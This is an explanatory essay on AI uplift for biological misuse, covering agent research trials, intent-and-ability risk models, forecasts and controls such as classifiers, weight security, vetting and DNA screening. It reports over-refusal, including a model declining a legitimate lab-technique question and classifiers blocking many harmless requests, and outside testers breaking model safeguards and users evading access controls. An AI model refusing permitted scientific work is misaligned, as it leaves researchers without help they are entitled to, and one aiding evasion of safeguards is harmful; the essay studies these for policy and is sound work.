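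Agents have also been slow to change course. According to R&D World, researchers gave AI agents the central questions of unpublished AI papers, along with six days and a $3,000 budget, and then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. The agents' own reviews found many of the weaknesses that the graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half the budget unspent.

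Those agents mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 on TasteVal, so the model's age probably explains some of the difference from Opus 5.5's result. The kind of task explains more. TasteVal supplies the problem and defines what counts as progress, while the assessments by Epoch's staff and in the papers also covered whether a model had recognised what was important. Models now seem to be good at judging what to try next towards a goal they can measure, but worse at judging what a surprising result means.

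After a biology experiment fails, someone usually has to interpret the results and choose the next experiment. LabBench's agents interpreted earlier laboratory results well but seldom chose the right next experiment, which suggests that AI skill in software does not yet carry over fully to biology. Biology gives slower and noisier feedback than software, and the record of what somebody did at the bench is often incomplete.

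#### Learning from experience

An expert who moves to a new laboratory improves by learning from failures there. It is less clear whether a model can do the same. Epoch AI tests this by having models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported little evidence that the models learned from their earlier games.

In one version of the test, Epoch AI gave the models all the tactical and strategic advice that an experienced player could think of. The advice helped them achieve 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, depending on the model. This modest gain is weak evidence that writing down an expert's knowledge is not enough to pass on the expert's ability. But the test covered only one game and involved models rather than people, and newer models may do better.

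In a laboratory, a model that does not learn from experience depends on its user to record what has happened and tell it again. A careful user can do much of this with good notes, but a novice does not yet know what to write down.

### Teams of agents

If know-how is spread across a team, one copy of a model may not be enough. A user can run many copies and give each a different job, as a manager would with specialists. Anthropic made the best-known attempt to do this in biology. It announced on 23 September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's layout resembles that of CRISPR, a natural defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool.

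The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours (950 × 21). One person working 2,000 hours a year would take about ten years to work that long, although an agent's hour and a person's hour are hardly equivalent.

The discovery is disputed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", and reports that a Copenhagen team had already studied the same enzymes for four years. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic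 suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology staff cannot see them.

Even on Anthropic's account, the search is limited evidence that agents can replace a team's collective knowledge. A database search is easy to divide, because each agent can take a share of the records and needs little from the others. The communal knowledge Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes arises when people with different training work on the same problem for a long time. Human scientists set the direction and did all the laboratory work. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. Finding out takes experiments, which 950 agents cannot do any faster than the people in the laboratory.

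#### What agents lose at a handover, and what they don't

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how human teams lose know-how whenever one group hands work to another. AI agents may avoid this problem in work done entirely on computers. Jaffe and Sherburn tested such a handover with Claude Opus 4.8. They compared a single agent that did everything with an arrangement in which one copy designed the experiments and another ran them, exchanging only written descriptions and reports. Dividing the work nearly doubled the cost but did no measurable harm to the results. The multiplier was 0.84 for the divided work and 0.80 for the single agent.

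A team of agents can also save its notes and start again later with the same members, whereas a human team that breaks up loses much of what it knew. For projects that consist of reading, calculating and writing code, this is a serious reason to doubt that collective knowledge will remain a barrier. A small group could also get written advice on several specialities without recruiting a specialist in each, which would make some of the work of combining those specialities easier.

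Agents are less useful for catching each other's mistakes. Copies of one model have the same gaps, so a second copy may approve an error for the same reason the first one made it. A human team benefits from members who trained elsewhere and find the local habits strange. Using models from several companies might help a little, but those models have probably learned from much the same text.

Adding agents also adds no information about the place where people are working. The agents could learn more about it by asking more and better questions or looking through a camera, and they would have more to work with if the group kept good records. No published trial appears to compare people using a team of agents with people using a single model in an unfamiliar laboratory.

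## Who gains most: novices, trained scientists or states

A model's help leads to deliberate harm only if it reaches someone who wants to do harm and can overcome the other obstacles. People who want to kill on a large scale seem to be rare, and so are people with the skill to do it using biology. One influential argument about AI starts from the observation that the same person has seldom had both the desire and the skill.

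### Intent and ability in one person

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early version of this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He noted that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to put similar destruction within reach of individuals, because "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs over 17 years, and Joy thought it lucky that he had trained in mathematics rather than molecular biology.

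*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) describes similar warnings that followed, including a 2003 article that described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off" and a 2008 article that imagined people of average intelligence making new organisms in their garages. The paper treats the idea that amateur biology would equip terrorists as a myth. More than a quarter of a century after Joy's essay, no individual has caused the kind of destruction he feared.

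In January 2026 Amodei applied the argument to language models. He finds Joy too pessimistic about technology in general but shares his worry about individuals. He expects a powerful model to "break the correlation between ability and motive", because it would give a virologist's skill to an angry person who never had the discipline to study.

Some people do have both the intent and the ability to cause harm. Kaczynski avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Amodei argues that such people are rare enough to become famous, and that even they did not use a contagious agent.

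#### How well the link is supported

Amodei cites no measurement of the correlation, and one would be hard to make because people who want to kill thousands but don't know how mostly leave no record.

Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's theory. He replies that this is a selection effect. If an attack takes a lot of ability, the people who succeed at it will be capable, even if most people with the same motive are not. He is right, but this also means that a list of past attackers can't confirm his theory. His better evidence is that crimes which take little skill, such as school shootings, attract a different sort of person.

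By contrast, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models attacks by lone individuals and assumes that trained biologists are the most likely to try. Among people able to make a virus, the model puts the yearly rate of attempts at 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates, 0.03 per million for other science graduates and 0.01 per million for everyone else. The two views are compatible, because Amodei is writing about the wish to kill, while Righetti's figures are for attempts by one method, which a biologist is presumably more likely to think of. Righetti's figures are largely judgements too.

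The correlation between intent and ability also matters less than it first appears. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has some dangerous skill. If intent and ability were unrelated, one in 1,000 of the people with intent would have the skill, and giving it to everybody would multiply the number of capable attackers by 1,000. If the two were negatively correlated, so that only one in 10,000 of the people with intent had the skill, giving it to everybody would multiply the number by 10,000. In both cases everyone with intent would end up with the skill, so the correlation affects only the size of the increase, not the final number of capable attackers.

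#### Training brings colleagues

Trained people may be safe because others watch them, rather than because of their character. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists at a large American research institution, notes that official guidance expects them to practise a "culture of responsibility", which often means watching for risks and seeking outside help when something seems wrong. Trainees also spend years under supervisors who might notice odd behaviour. But the guidance only describes what scientists ought to do, and Ivins had many colleagues in his laboratory, so working among others may not prevent misuse.

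Trained people may rarely attack anyone because degree courses select for character, or because colleagues supervise them. Under either explanation, a model that teaches the general public adds risk, because novices gain the skill without the selection or the supervision. The supervision explanation is more reassuring about scientists who use AI at work, since they still have the same colleagues.

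#### Whether people would choose this method

Amodei's favourite objection to his own argument is that unskilled attackers might not want to use biology even if they could. An attack would take months of patience, could infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. He adds that methods of mass murder go in and out of fashion for reasons that have little to do with technology.

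He nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and some ideological terrorists, such as the 11 September hijackers, are very patient. The online essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* goes further and argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was too hard, and that many people and groups would cause a catastrophe if they could. The record can't settle this, because the good behaviour of thousands of biologists is evidence that few people with the skill intend harm, but we can learn very little from it about people without the skill.

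### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple product shows what copied skill might change:

expected number of capable attackers = *N* × *s* × *b*

*N* is the number of people with intent, *s* is the share of them who have the skill, and *b* is the share of those skilled people who would get past every other barrier, such as money, materials, secrecy and the police. The numbers below are invented.

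| Case | *N* | *s* | *b* | Capable attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Ten times as many have the skill | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| Ten times as many have the skill, but the new ones cannot pass the other barriers | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Everyone has the skill, and one in 1,000 of the new ones passes the other barriers | 1,000 | 100% | 0.11% | 1.1 |

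In the second case, only the middle term rises, and the result rises in proportion. People who worry about uplift usually have this case in mind.

In the third case, another barrier still stops people who gain the skill. One person had the skill at the start, with a 10% chance of passing the other barriers, and nine more people acquire it. If none of the nine can get hold of a suitable laboratory, the average chance across all ten falls to 1% and the expected number of attackers doesn't change. This could easily happen in biology, because the training that gives people the skill also tends to give them access to a laboratory, while a model supplies only the skill.

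The fourth case shows the risk of relying too heavily on the other barriers. They stop 999 of every 1,000 newly skilled people, but the expected number of attackers still rises to 11 times what it was.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a more developed model in *Who Should We Fear More* to ask who would most likely be behind a biological incident. They treat the incident as the end of a chain of steps that an actor must complete in full. Weak actors far outnumber strong ones, and an actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. If each of *n* actors has probability *p* of completing any one of *k* independent steps, the expected number who complete them all is *n* × *p*^*k*.

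Because *p* is multiplied by itself for each additional step, a long chain puts weak actors at a much greater disadvantage. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that a powerful actor would probably be responsible for any incident, even though weak actors outnumber powerful ones. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

In another invented example, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at each step and 10 strong actors each have an 80% chance.

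| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.1 |

A model could have much the same effect without removing any steps. If it raised the weak actors' chance of success at each of the five steps from 10% to 20%, their expected successes would rise from 0.1 to 3.2, nearly as many as the strong actors would have. Modest help with every step can therefore add more expected successes than dramatic help with one.

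Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits actors most. If each weak actor in the example had only a one in 100,000 chance of completing one of the five steps, the expected number of successes for the group would be 0.1, even if every actor were certain to complete the other four.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that real biology is like this. He thinks one stage of developing a new agent that could cause a global catastrophe is vastly harder than all the others, because it depends on information about the outside world that neither a laboratory nor an AI system can supply. He estimates that this stage is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier ones, but gives no measurements to support the figure. In his view, only well-resourced actors who set out to do harm could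 manage it, so he would watch for large programmes and worry less about amateurs. His argument is about new agents with global effects, so it offers little reassurance about known agents or smaller attacks.

### Comparing the three groups

Novices are by far the largest group, but they need help with nearly everything, including manual skill and judgement, which are the hardest to learn from text. Trained people are fewer and need less help, and states have their own experts.

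Righetti's model allows a rough comparison of people outside governments. In one scenario, AI coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. The last two columns below multiply Righetti's figures for the number of people, the share able to make a virus and the rate of attempts. They leave out the chance that somebody would stop the attempt.

| Group | People | Able to make a virus, now and with AI | Expected attempts a year, now | Expected attempts a year, with AI |
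|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Other science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.002 | 0.040 |

On these figures, biologists with doctorates account for about half of the expected attempts today, and AI doubles their expected attempts. But attempts by other science graduates rise 22-fold, to about 70% of the total. These graduates gain the most because there are many of them and they start with some relevant education. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would also make the two less-trained groups twice as likely to try.

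The result depends mainly on the rise from 1% to 11%, which is a hypothetical threshold. Active Site's trial of novices found no such rise with mid-2025 models.

#### The case for watching experts first

Some people in biosecurity think the focus on novices is a mistake, mainly because experts should benefit from a new model long before novices do. Someone who already knows the field can ask a model better questions, recognise a bad answer and fix small errors. If regulators wait until a trial finds that novices succeed, people with partial training may already have been benefiting for years. The few known attackers also tended to have some training. Such people may lack only one technique or a way past one recurring failure, which models are good at supplying.

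Experts don't always gain the most, though the argument about timing is persuasive. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices started close to zero on written problems and gained a great deal. The most accomplished experts may gain nothing on a familiar task, because they can already do it. The largest practical change is probably among people who can almost do the whole job, such as graduate students in a neighbouring field.

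The number of people in each group who intend harm also matters. If experts are as unlikely to intend harm as Amodei thinks, helping a very large number of novices a little could add more risk than helping a few experts a lot.

Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of how much experts gain. Such a trial is harder to design than one with novices because scientists vary more in experience; one may have three years and another twenty. A crossover design would reduce much of this problem by comparing each scientist with themselves. Each would do one task with a model and a similar task without it, and half would start with the model. Even a result as simple as "postdocs finish routine work 30% sooner" would be useful, and researchers could get it with harmless materials.

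#### What a state gains

A government that wants biological weapons can hire biologists, build laboratories and wait, so a model can give it little that it couldn't get in other ways. The model can still save time in reading, planning and analysis, and faster work gives other governments less time to notice and respond. A model might also let a secret programme manage with fewer specialists, leaving fewer people who might defect.

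A model does not remove fear of the leader or promotion for loyalty, which did so much harm to Iraq's weapons programs. States are also more vulnerable than lone attackers to threats of retaliation. The most worrying government may be one with money and some trained people but little experience, since it has enough expertise to use a model's advice and still has a lot to learn.

### Five cases from Anthropic

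Most of the evidence so far comes from trials and risk models, and little is public about what real users do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used its model Claude for potentially dangerous biology. Four had some link to a state, such as a military institute or a national research programme, and all of them involved attempts to avoid the company's controls on who may use its models. Anthropic banned the accounts and did not name the people, institutions or countries.

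Anthropic could not determine the purpose of the work and writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Some press reports made stronger claims. For example, Vicens and Baptista (2026) begin *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* by saying that the company broke up attempts to use Claude to develop biological weapons.

The help that the scientists received varied widely. In one case, safeguards on the stronger models limited a researcher to two of the weakest, and Anthropic judges that these provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design over several weeks. In another, a more recent model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the design of the experiments. That saves a trained scientist a lot of time, but it isn't evidence that the model enabled work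 the scientist couldn't otherwise have done, and a grant application only proposes research.

Anthropic's filters hardly interfered in two cases, which the company says was by design. It had built them mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, but the users in these cases were experts doing unfamiliar work that could also lead to medicines. This supports the argument for watching experts, because safeguards designed to stop novices can miss them.

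Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can tell whether the work in these cases was connected to a government weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know the researchers' earlier publications, institutions and funding, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. A military connection is not enough, since the American armed forces also pay for research on infectious diseases to protect their troops.

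Koblentz said that hiding one's identity might be a sign of a secret programme, but that scientists in a country where Claude is unavailable might also do it to get the best tools for their careers. Another specialist, who asked Gounder for anonymity, offered the same innocent explanation. Anthropic's wider search partly supports this. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

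We also can't infer from the five cases how many novices try. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and a beginner's clumsy request that a filter blocks at once would make a poor case study. The company thinks users who openly state bad intentions are often unsophisticated, while skilled users can make their requests look like normal research. So the most capable users may be the hardest to identify, and some may never appear in such a report.

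The same publication has better evidence about skilled users with clear aims, though it concerns conventional weapons, not biology. In four cases, groups in Yemen, Russia and China used Claude to develop software for weapons systems. According to Anthropic, they already had the relevant expertise and equipment. The Yemeni group used Claude in place of software engineers and test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Claude evidently saved these groups a lot of programming, but the cases are not evidence that it can turn complete beginners into weapons engineers.

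### What forecasters expect

There have been no AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate the risk of one, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. In 2025, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for a series of hypothetical situations, including 13 in which AI had gained a particular ability. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

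| Situation | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3% means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means one every 67 years. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

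Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already about five times their baseline.

Later forecasts don't show such a jump. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people for a similar estimate later in 2025, before the results of Active Site's trial came out, and the median was again 0.3%. The forecasters were different, and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. But the most likely explanation is that a high score on a written test seemed more alarming when it was hypothetical. People may have imagined that a model able to pass could also do many other things.

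Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing that the models had not significantly helped the novices. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for their estimates if a future trial found that 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, against 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that novices' laboratory skill mattered, but that a fivefold increase in it would only roughly double the risk.

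Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round of that survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so the risk from misuse alone must be smaller.

Righetti estimates the annual chance that a deliberate attack by an individual or very small group causes an epidemic at 0.15% now and 1.0% if AI provides the coaching described above and nobody adds further protection. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate for today. These figures exclude attacks by states.

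## What can be controlled when skill can be copied

Governments controlled weapons expertise long before language models existed. Their methods work best when experts are few, officials can identify them, and training a new one takes years. None of these conditions holds for the knowledge in a model that anyone can download. But controls on people still protect tacit knowledge that nobody can copy as a file, such as manual skill and the experience of working in a weapons team.

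### Controls on people

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists were left with little or no pay. The next year, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. It eventually supported tens of thousands of people. The scheme was practical because most of the scientists worked at known institutes and their salaries were tiny by Western standards.

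There is some evidence that the grants worked. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian scientists with relevant skills. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. But the question was hypothetical, and people who win grants may differ from those who don't. Money also went to many people it was not meant for. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed a sample of projects in a similar American programme and found that more than half of the people paid had never claimed any weapons experience.

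Visa vetting is meant to stop people from learning the skill. In the UK, many foreign students have needed clearance before starting sensitive postgraduate courses since 2007, and many foreign researchers have needed it since 2021. University admission is a good point for a check because the course takes years and applicants have to give their names. The burden falls mostly on people who mean no harm. In 2003 the equivalent American check took 67 days on average.

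Export rules cover teaching and advice as well as goods. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. EU and UK rules restrict technical assistance, such as training, when it is meant for weapons of mass destruction. But these rules mostly exempt published information, because nobody can trace who reads it, and open-weight models have published weights.

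In mid-2026 the US government tried this kind of rule on two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is the version of Anthropic's strongest model that anyone can use, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Digit.fyi reports that the controls restricted access by foreign nationals, and that Anthropic prepared to restore Fable 5 worldwide after the government lifted them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations. Checking passports would be much harder for a company with millions of customers than for a laboratory with a few dozen staff. This kind of rule also could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

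The older controls may even become more valuable. If written advice is easy to get, the scarce part of a weapons programme is the person who has done the work before, like the specialists who went to Stepnogorsk. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that governments could limit the damage from stolen secrets by giving staff less reason to go and work for the thief, because documents are often not useful without people's implicit knowledge.

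### Safeguards on closed models

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can check every request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's use of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous biology. When a classifier detects it, the system passes the request to a weaker model, which can give less help. Anthropic also lists after-the-fact monitoring, access controls, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and a process for responding quickly to new weaknesses.

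The classifiers can't easily separate harmless work from harmful work because the two can look the same. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that researchers developed by studying snake venom.

Outside testers usually find ways past such safeguards, but doing so has become harder. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. Breaking those against biological misuse took its experts about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Seven hours of expert time won't stop a determined state, but it is an obstacle for a novice, who may also lose the account after the first few attempts.

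#### Thresholds

Anthropic decides how strong a model's safeguards should be by comparing the model with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help with known weapons, and CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly placed its best models between the two, with varying confidence. It called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. It put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". In September it reached the same decision on Claude Opus 5.5, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the broader biological safeguards designed for Fable.

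In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a trial in which teams had 16 hours to work on one of two stand-in problems. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. With eight-hour days, that is more than seven times as long as the teams had. But the teams' plans probably wouldn't have worked. No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

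Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that tests like these will give advance warning of a sudden jump. The complaint about the score seems fair, because a threshold is much more convincing when a company says beforehand what result would cross it, as Anthropic did for the critical failures in its earlier planning trial.

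The wording of the threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout a weapons project. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the new threshold is higher, so a model that would have crossed the old one might not cross it.

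It is also hard to test models thoroughly as fast as they are released. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the decision depends on tests that take a lot of human work, and that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 seems to date from May 2026. Anthropic released several stronger models between May and November. Trials with expert teams are better evidence than automated questions, but they are hard to repeat properly every few weeks.

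The law leaves most of these controls to the companies. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they set the thresholds themselves. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons under the code of practice written for the Act. The Act also applies to powerful open-weight models, though a developer can't add monitoring to copies that other people run.

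### Keeping the weights secret

All these safeguards fail if somebody steals the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) found 38 distinct ways an attacker might get them and described five levels of security. The lowest level keeps out amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would probably need government help to reach the highest level.

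Because model weights are large files, a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its data centre. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief who can copy 100 megabytes a second will have all of them in under six hours. At one megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, and somebody may well notice. Anthropic adopted a limit of this kind in 2025. It said at the time that its protections were aimed mainly at criminals and similar groups, not at the most sophisticated states.

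Good security stops thieves from getting a new level of skill early, but the protection is temporary because another developer will probably release an open-weight model that matches it within months. Security matters most just after a large advance, when there is no comparable model to download.

### Access for vetted scientists

Safeguards strict enough to stop misuse also block a lot of useful biology, so Anthropic gives some scientists a less restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through its Life Sciences Verification Program. By default, Anthropic keeps their conversations for 30 days to look for misuse. Some companies can't allow that with confidential research, so Anthropic is also building a system that runs the checks on data the customer stores.

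Vetting brings back the older kind of control, because the applicants are few enough to check and have names, employers and publications. They have also completed the long training that Amodei thinks selects against people who want to kill. Vetting therefore gives access to the model's full skill mainly to people who were already somewhat skilled.

Vetting users has the same weakness as a visa check, because a good record doesn't reveal what someone intends. The users in Anthropic's five September cases were working scientists who had tried to avoid its access controls. Checks on institutions also favour established laboratories, and a talented researcher in a poor country may have trouble proving their legitimacy to an American company.

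#### What refusals cost everyone else

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. By August 2026 the company had rewritten the classifiers' rules, which in its tests cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. People could again ask about their symptoms or their homework, but the company said Fable was still not usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said biologists and chemists would have to use the company's Opus models for now, while it worked with the US government on access to Mythos.

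Opus 5.5, released in September, also came with stronger safeguards. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick gave six models a tricky question about a laboratory technique on which little has been published (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, gave Opus 5 a mark of 75% and the open-weight models between 60% and 85%. The exercise cost $4.59 in total.

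The marks are weak evidence of which model is best, because there was only one question and the person who marked the answers had also written it. The refusal is more informative. Constantinides and Quick conclude that researchers in fields that Claude's safeguards flag will need a backup model. An open-weight backup has weaker safeguards and often no company watching for misuse. If many scientists turn to one, strict safeguards on closed models will push ordinary biology towards models with little or no monitoring.

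Some false alarms are unavoidable because so few people intend harm. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is part of a plan to hurt people, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it catches every harmful request, it will block about 1,000 harmless ones for each harmful one. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better classifiers would help researchers so much, and why a developer that is unsure of its classifiers will frustrate so many of them.

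### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. This is one of the few protections that still work after somebody downloads the weights, because the model has no dangerous knowledge to recover.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several small language models from scratch, removing documents about dangerous biology from the training text of some. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing cost. The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the unfiltered ones on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on another 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose developers had tried to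 suppress the knowledge after the initial training.

The study found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied along with the question. The models were tiny by the standards of late 2026, with about seven billion weights each, so the study couldn't show whether a much more capable model would work out what the filter had removed.

According to Constantin's October 2026 report, Moonshot partly limited the hacking skill of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Even after filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about five months behind a leading closed model in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

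Filtering is probably poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attacks on software rely on ordinary programming skills that no developer wants to remove. Biology contains more facts that a model can't work out from general principles, because they are accidents of evolution or small details that someone discovered in a lab. Filtering may therefore work better there, though nobody appears to have published a test of this on a leading model.

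The effect of filtering also depends on what kind of knowledge the filter removes. A model with web access can look up a fact that the filter removed. But novices with only the web did badly on the virology test, because its answers are hard to find by searching. If a filter removed that kind of know-how, web access might restore less of it.

Filtering out information about dangerous viruses also makes a model less helpful to people who treat or study them. A developer with closed weights can train a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for vetted scientists, if it pays for both, while a developer that releases open weights has to make one choice for everybody. Most developers who release open weights have no legal duty to filter.

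### Materials, equipment and synthesis orders

Someone with a perfect written plan still needs living material and a place to work. Neither can be downloaded, and many suppliers already keep records.

Many companies that make DNA to order screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Staff look more closely at anything that raises a concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) recommends strengthening this screening as a defence "at the digital-physical boundary". Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a model, a textbook or a colleague, and it doesn't get weaker when computing gets cheaper.

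The law is stricter about pathogens than about synthesis. At the start of 2026, no law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK required every synthesis company to screen its orders.

| | Holding dangerous pathogens | Exports | Synthesis orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Laboratories must register, and the FBI checks people with access | Licences for listed pathogens, toxins and equipment | A 2024 framework tied to federal research funding, which the president ordered officials to revise or replace in May 2025 |
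| EU | EU rules mainly protect workers, and security is largely a matter for national law | Licences under the dual-use regulation of 2021 | Compulsory screening proposed by the Commission in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act |
| UK | Laboratories must notify the government, and the police can require security measures | Licences under national law | Voluntary government guidance since October 2024 |

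Such rules can develop slowly, as they have in the United States. The April 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. The May 2025 order gave the White House science office 90 days to produce a new version, and the office missed the deadline. In early 2026, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would require the companies themselves to screen. Only a statute would cover private buyers without federal funding.

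The main weakness of access rules is that they don't stop authorised users from misusing what they handle. Bruce Ivins, the apparent sender of the anthrax letters, worked with anthrax as part of his job. Strict licensing of many materials and machines would also burden thousands of laboratories that use them for ordinary work. Only some items are both necessary for serious harm and rare in ordinary work, and access rules work best for those.

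In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, experts thought that safeguards and compulsory screening together would remove most of the risk added by AI that let half of non-experts make a virus. They judged the two measures together, so we can't tell from their answers how much each would reduce the risk.

### Whether to limit access or prepare for its spread

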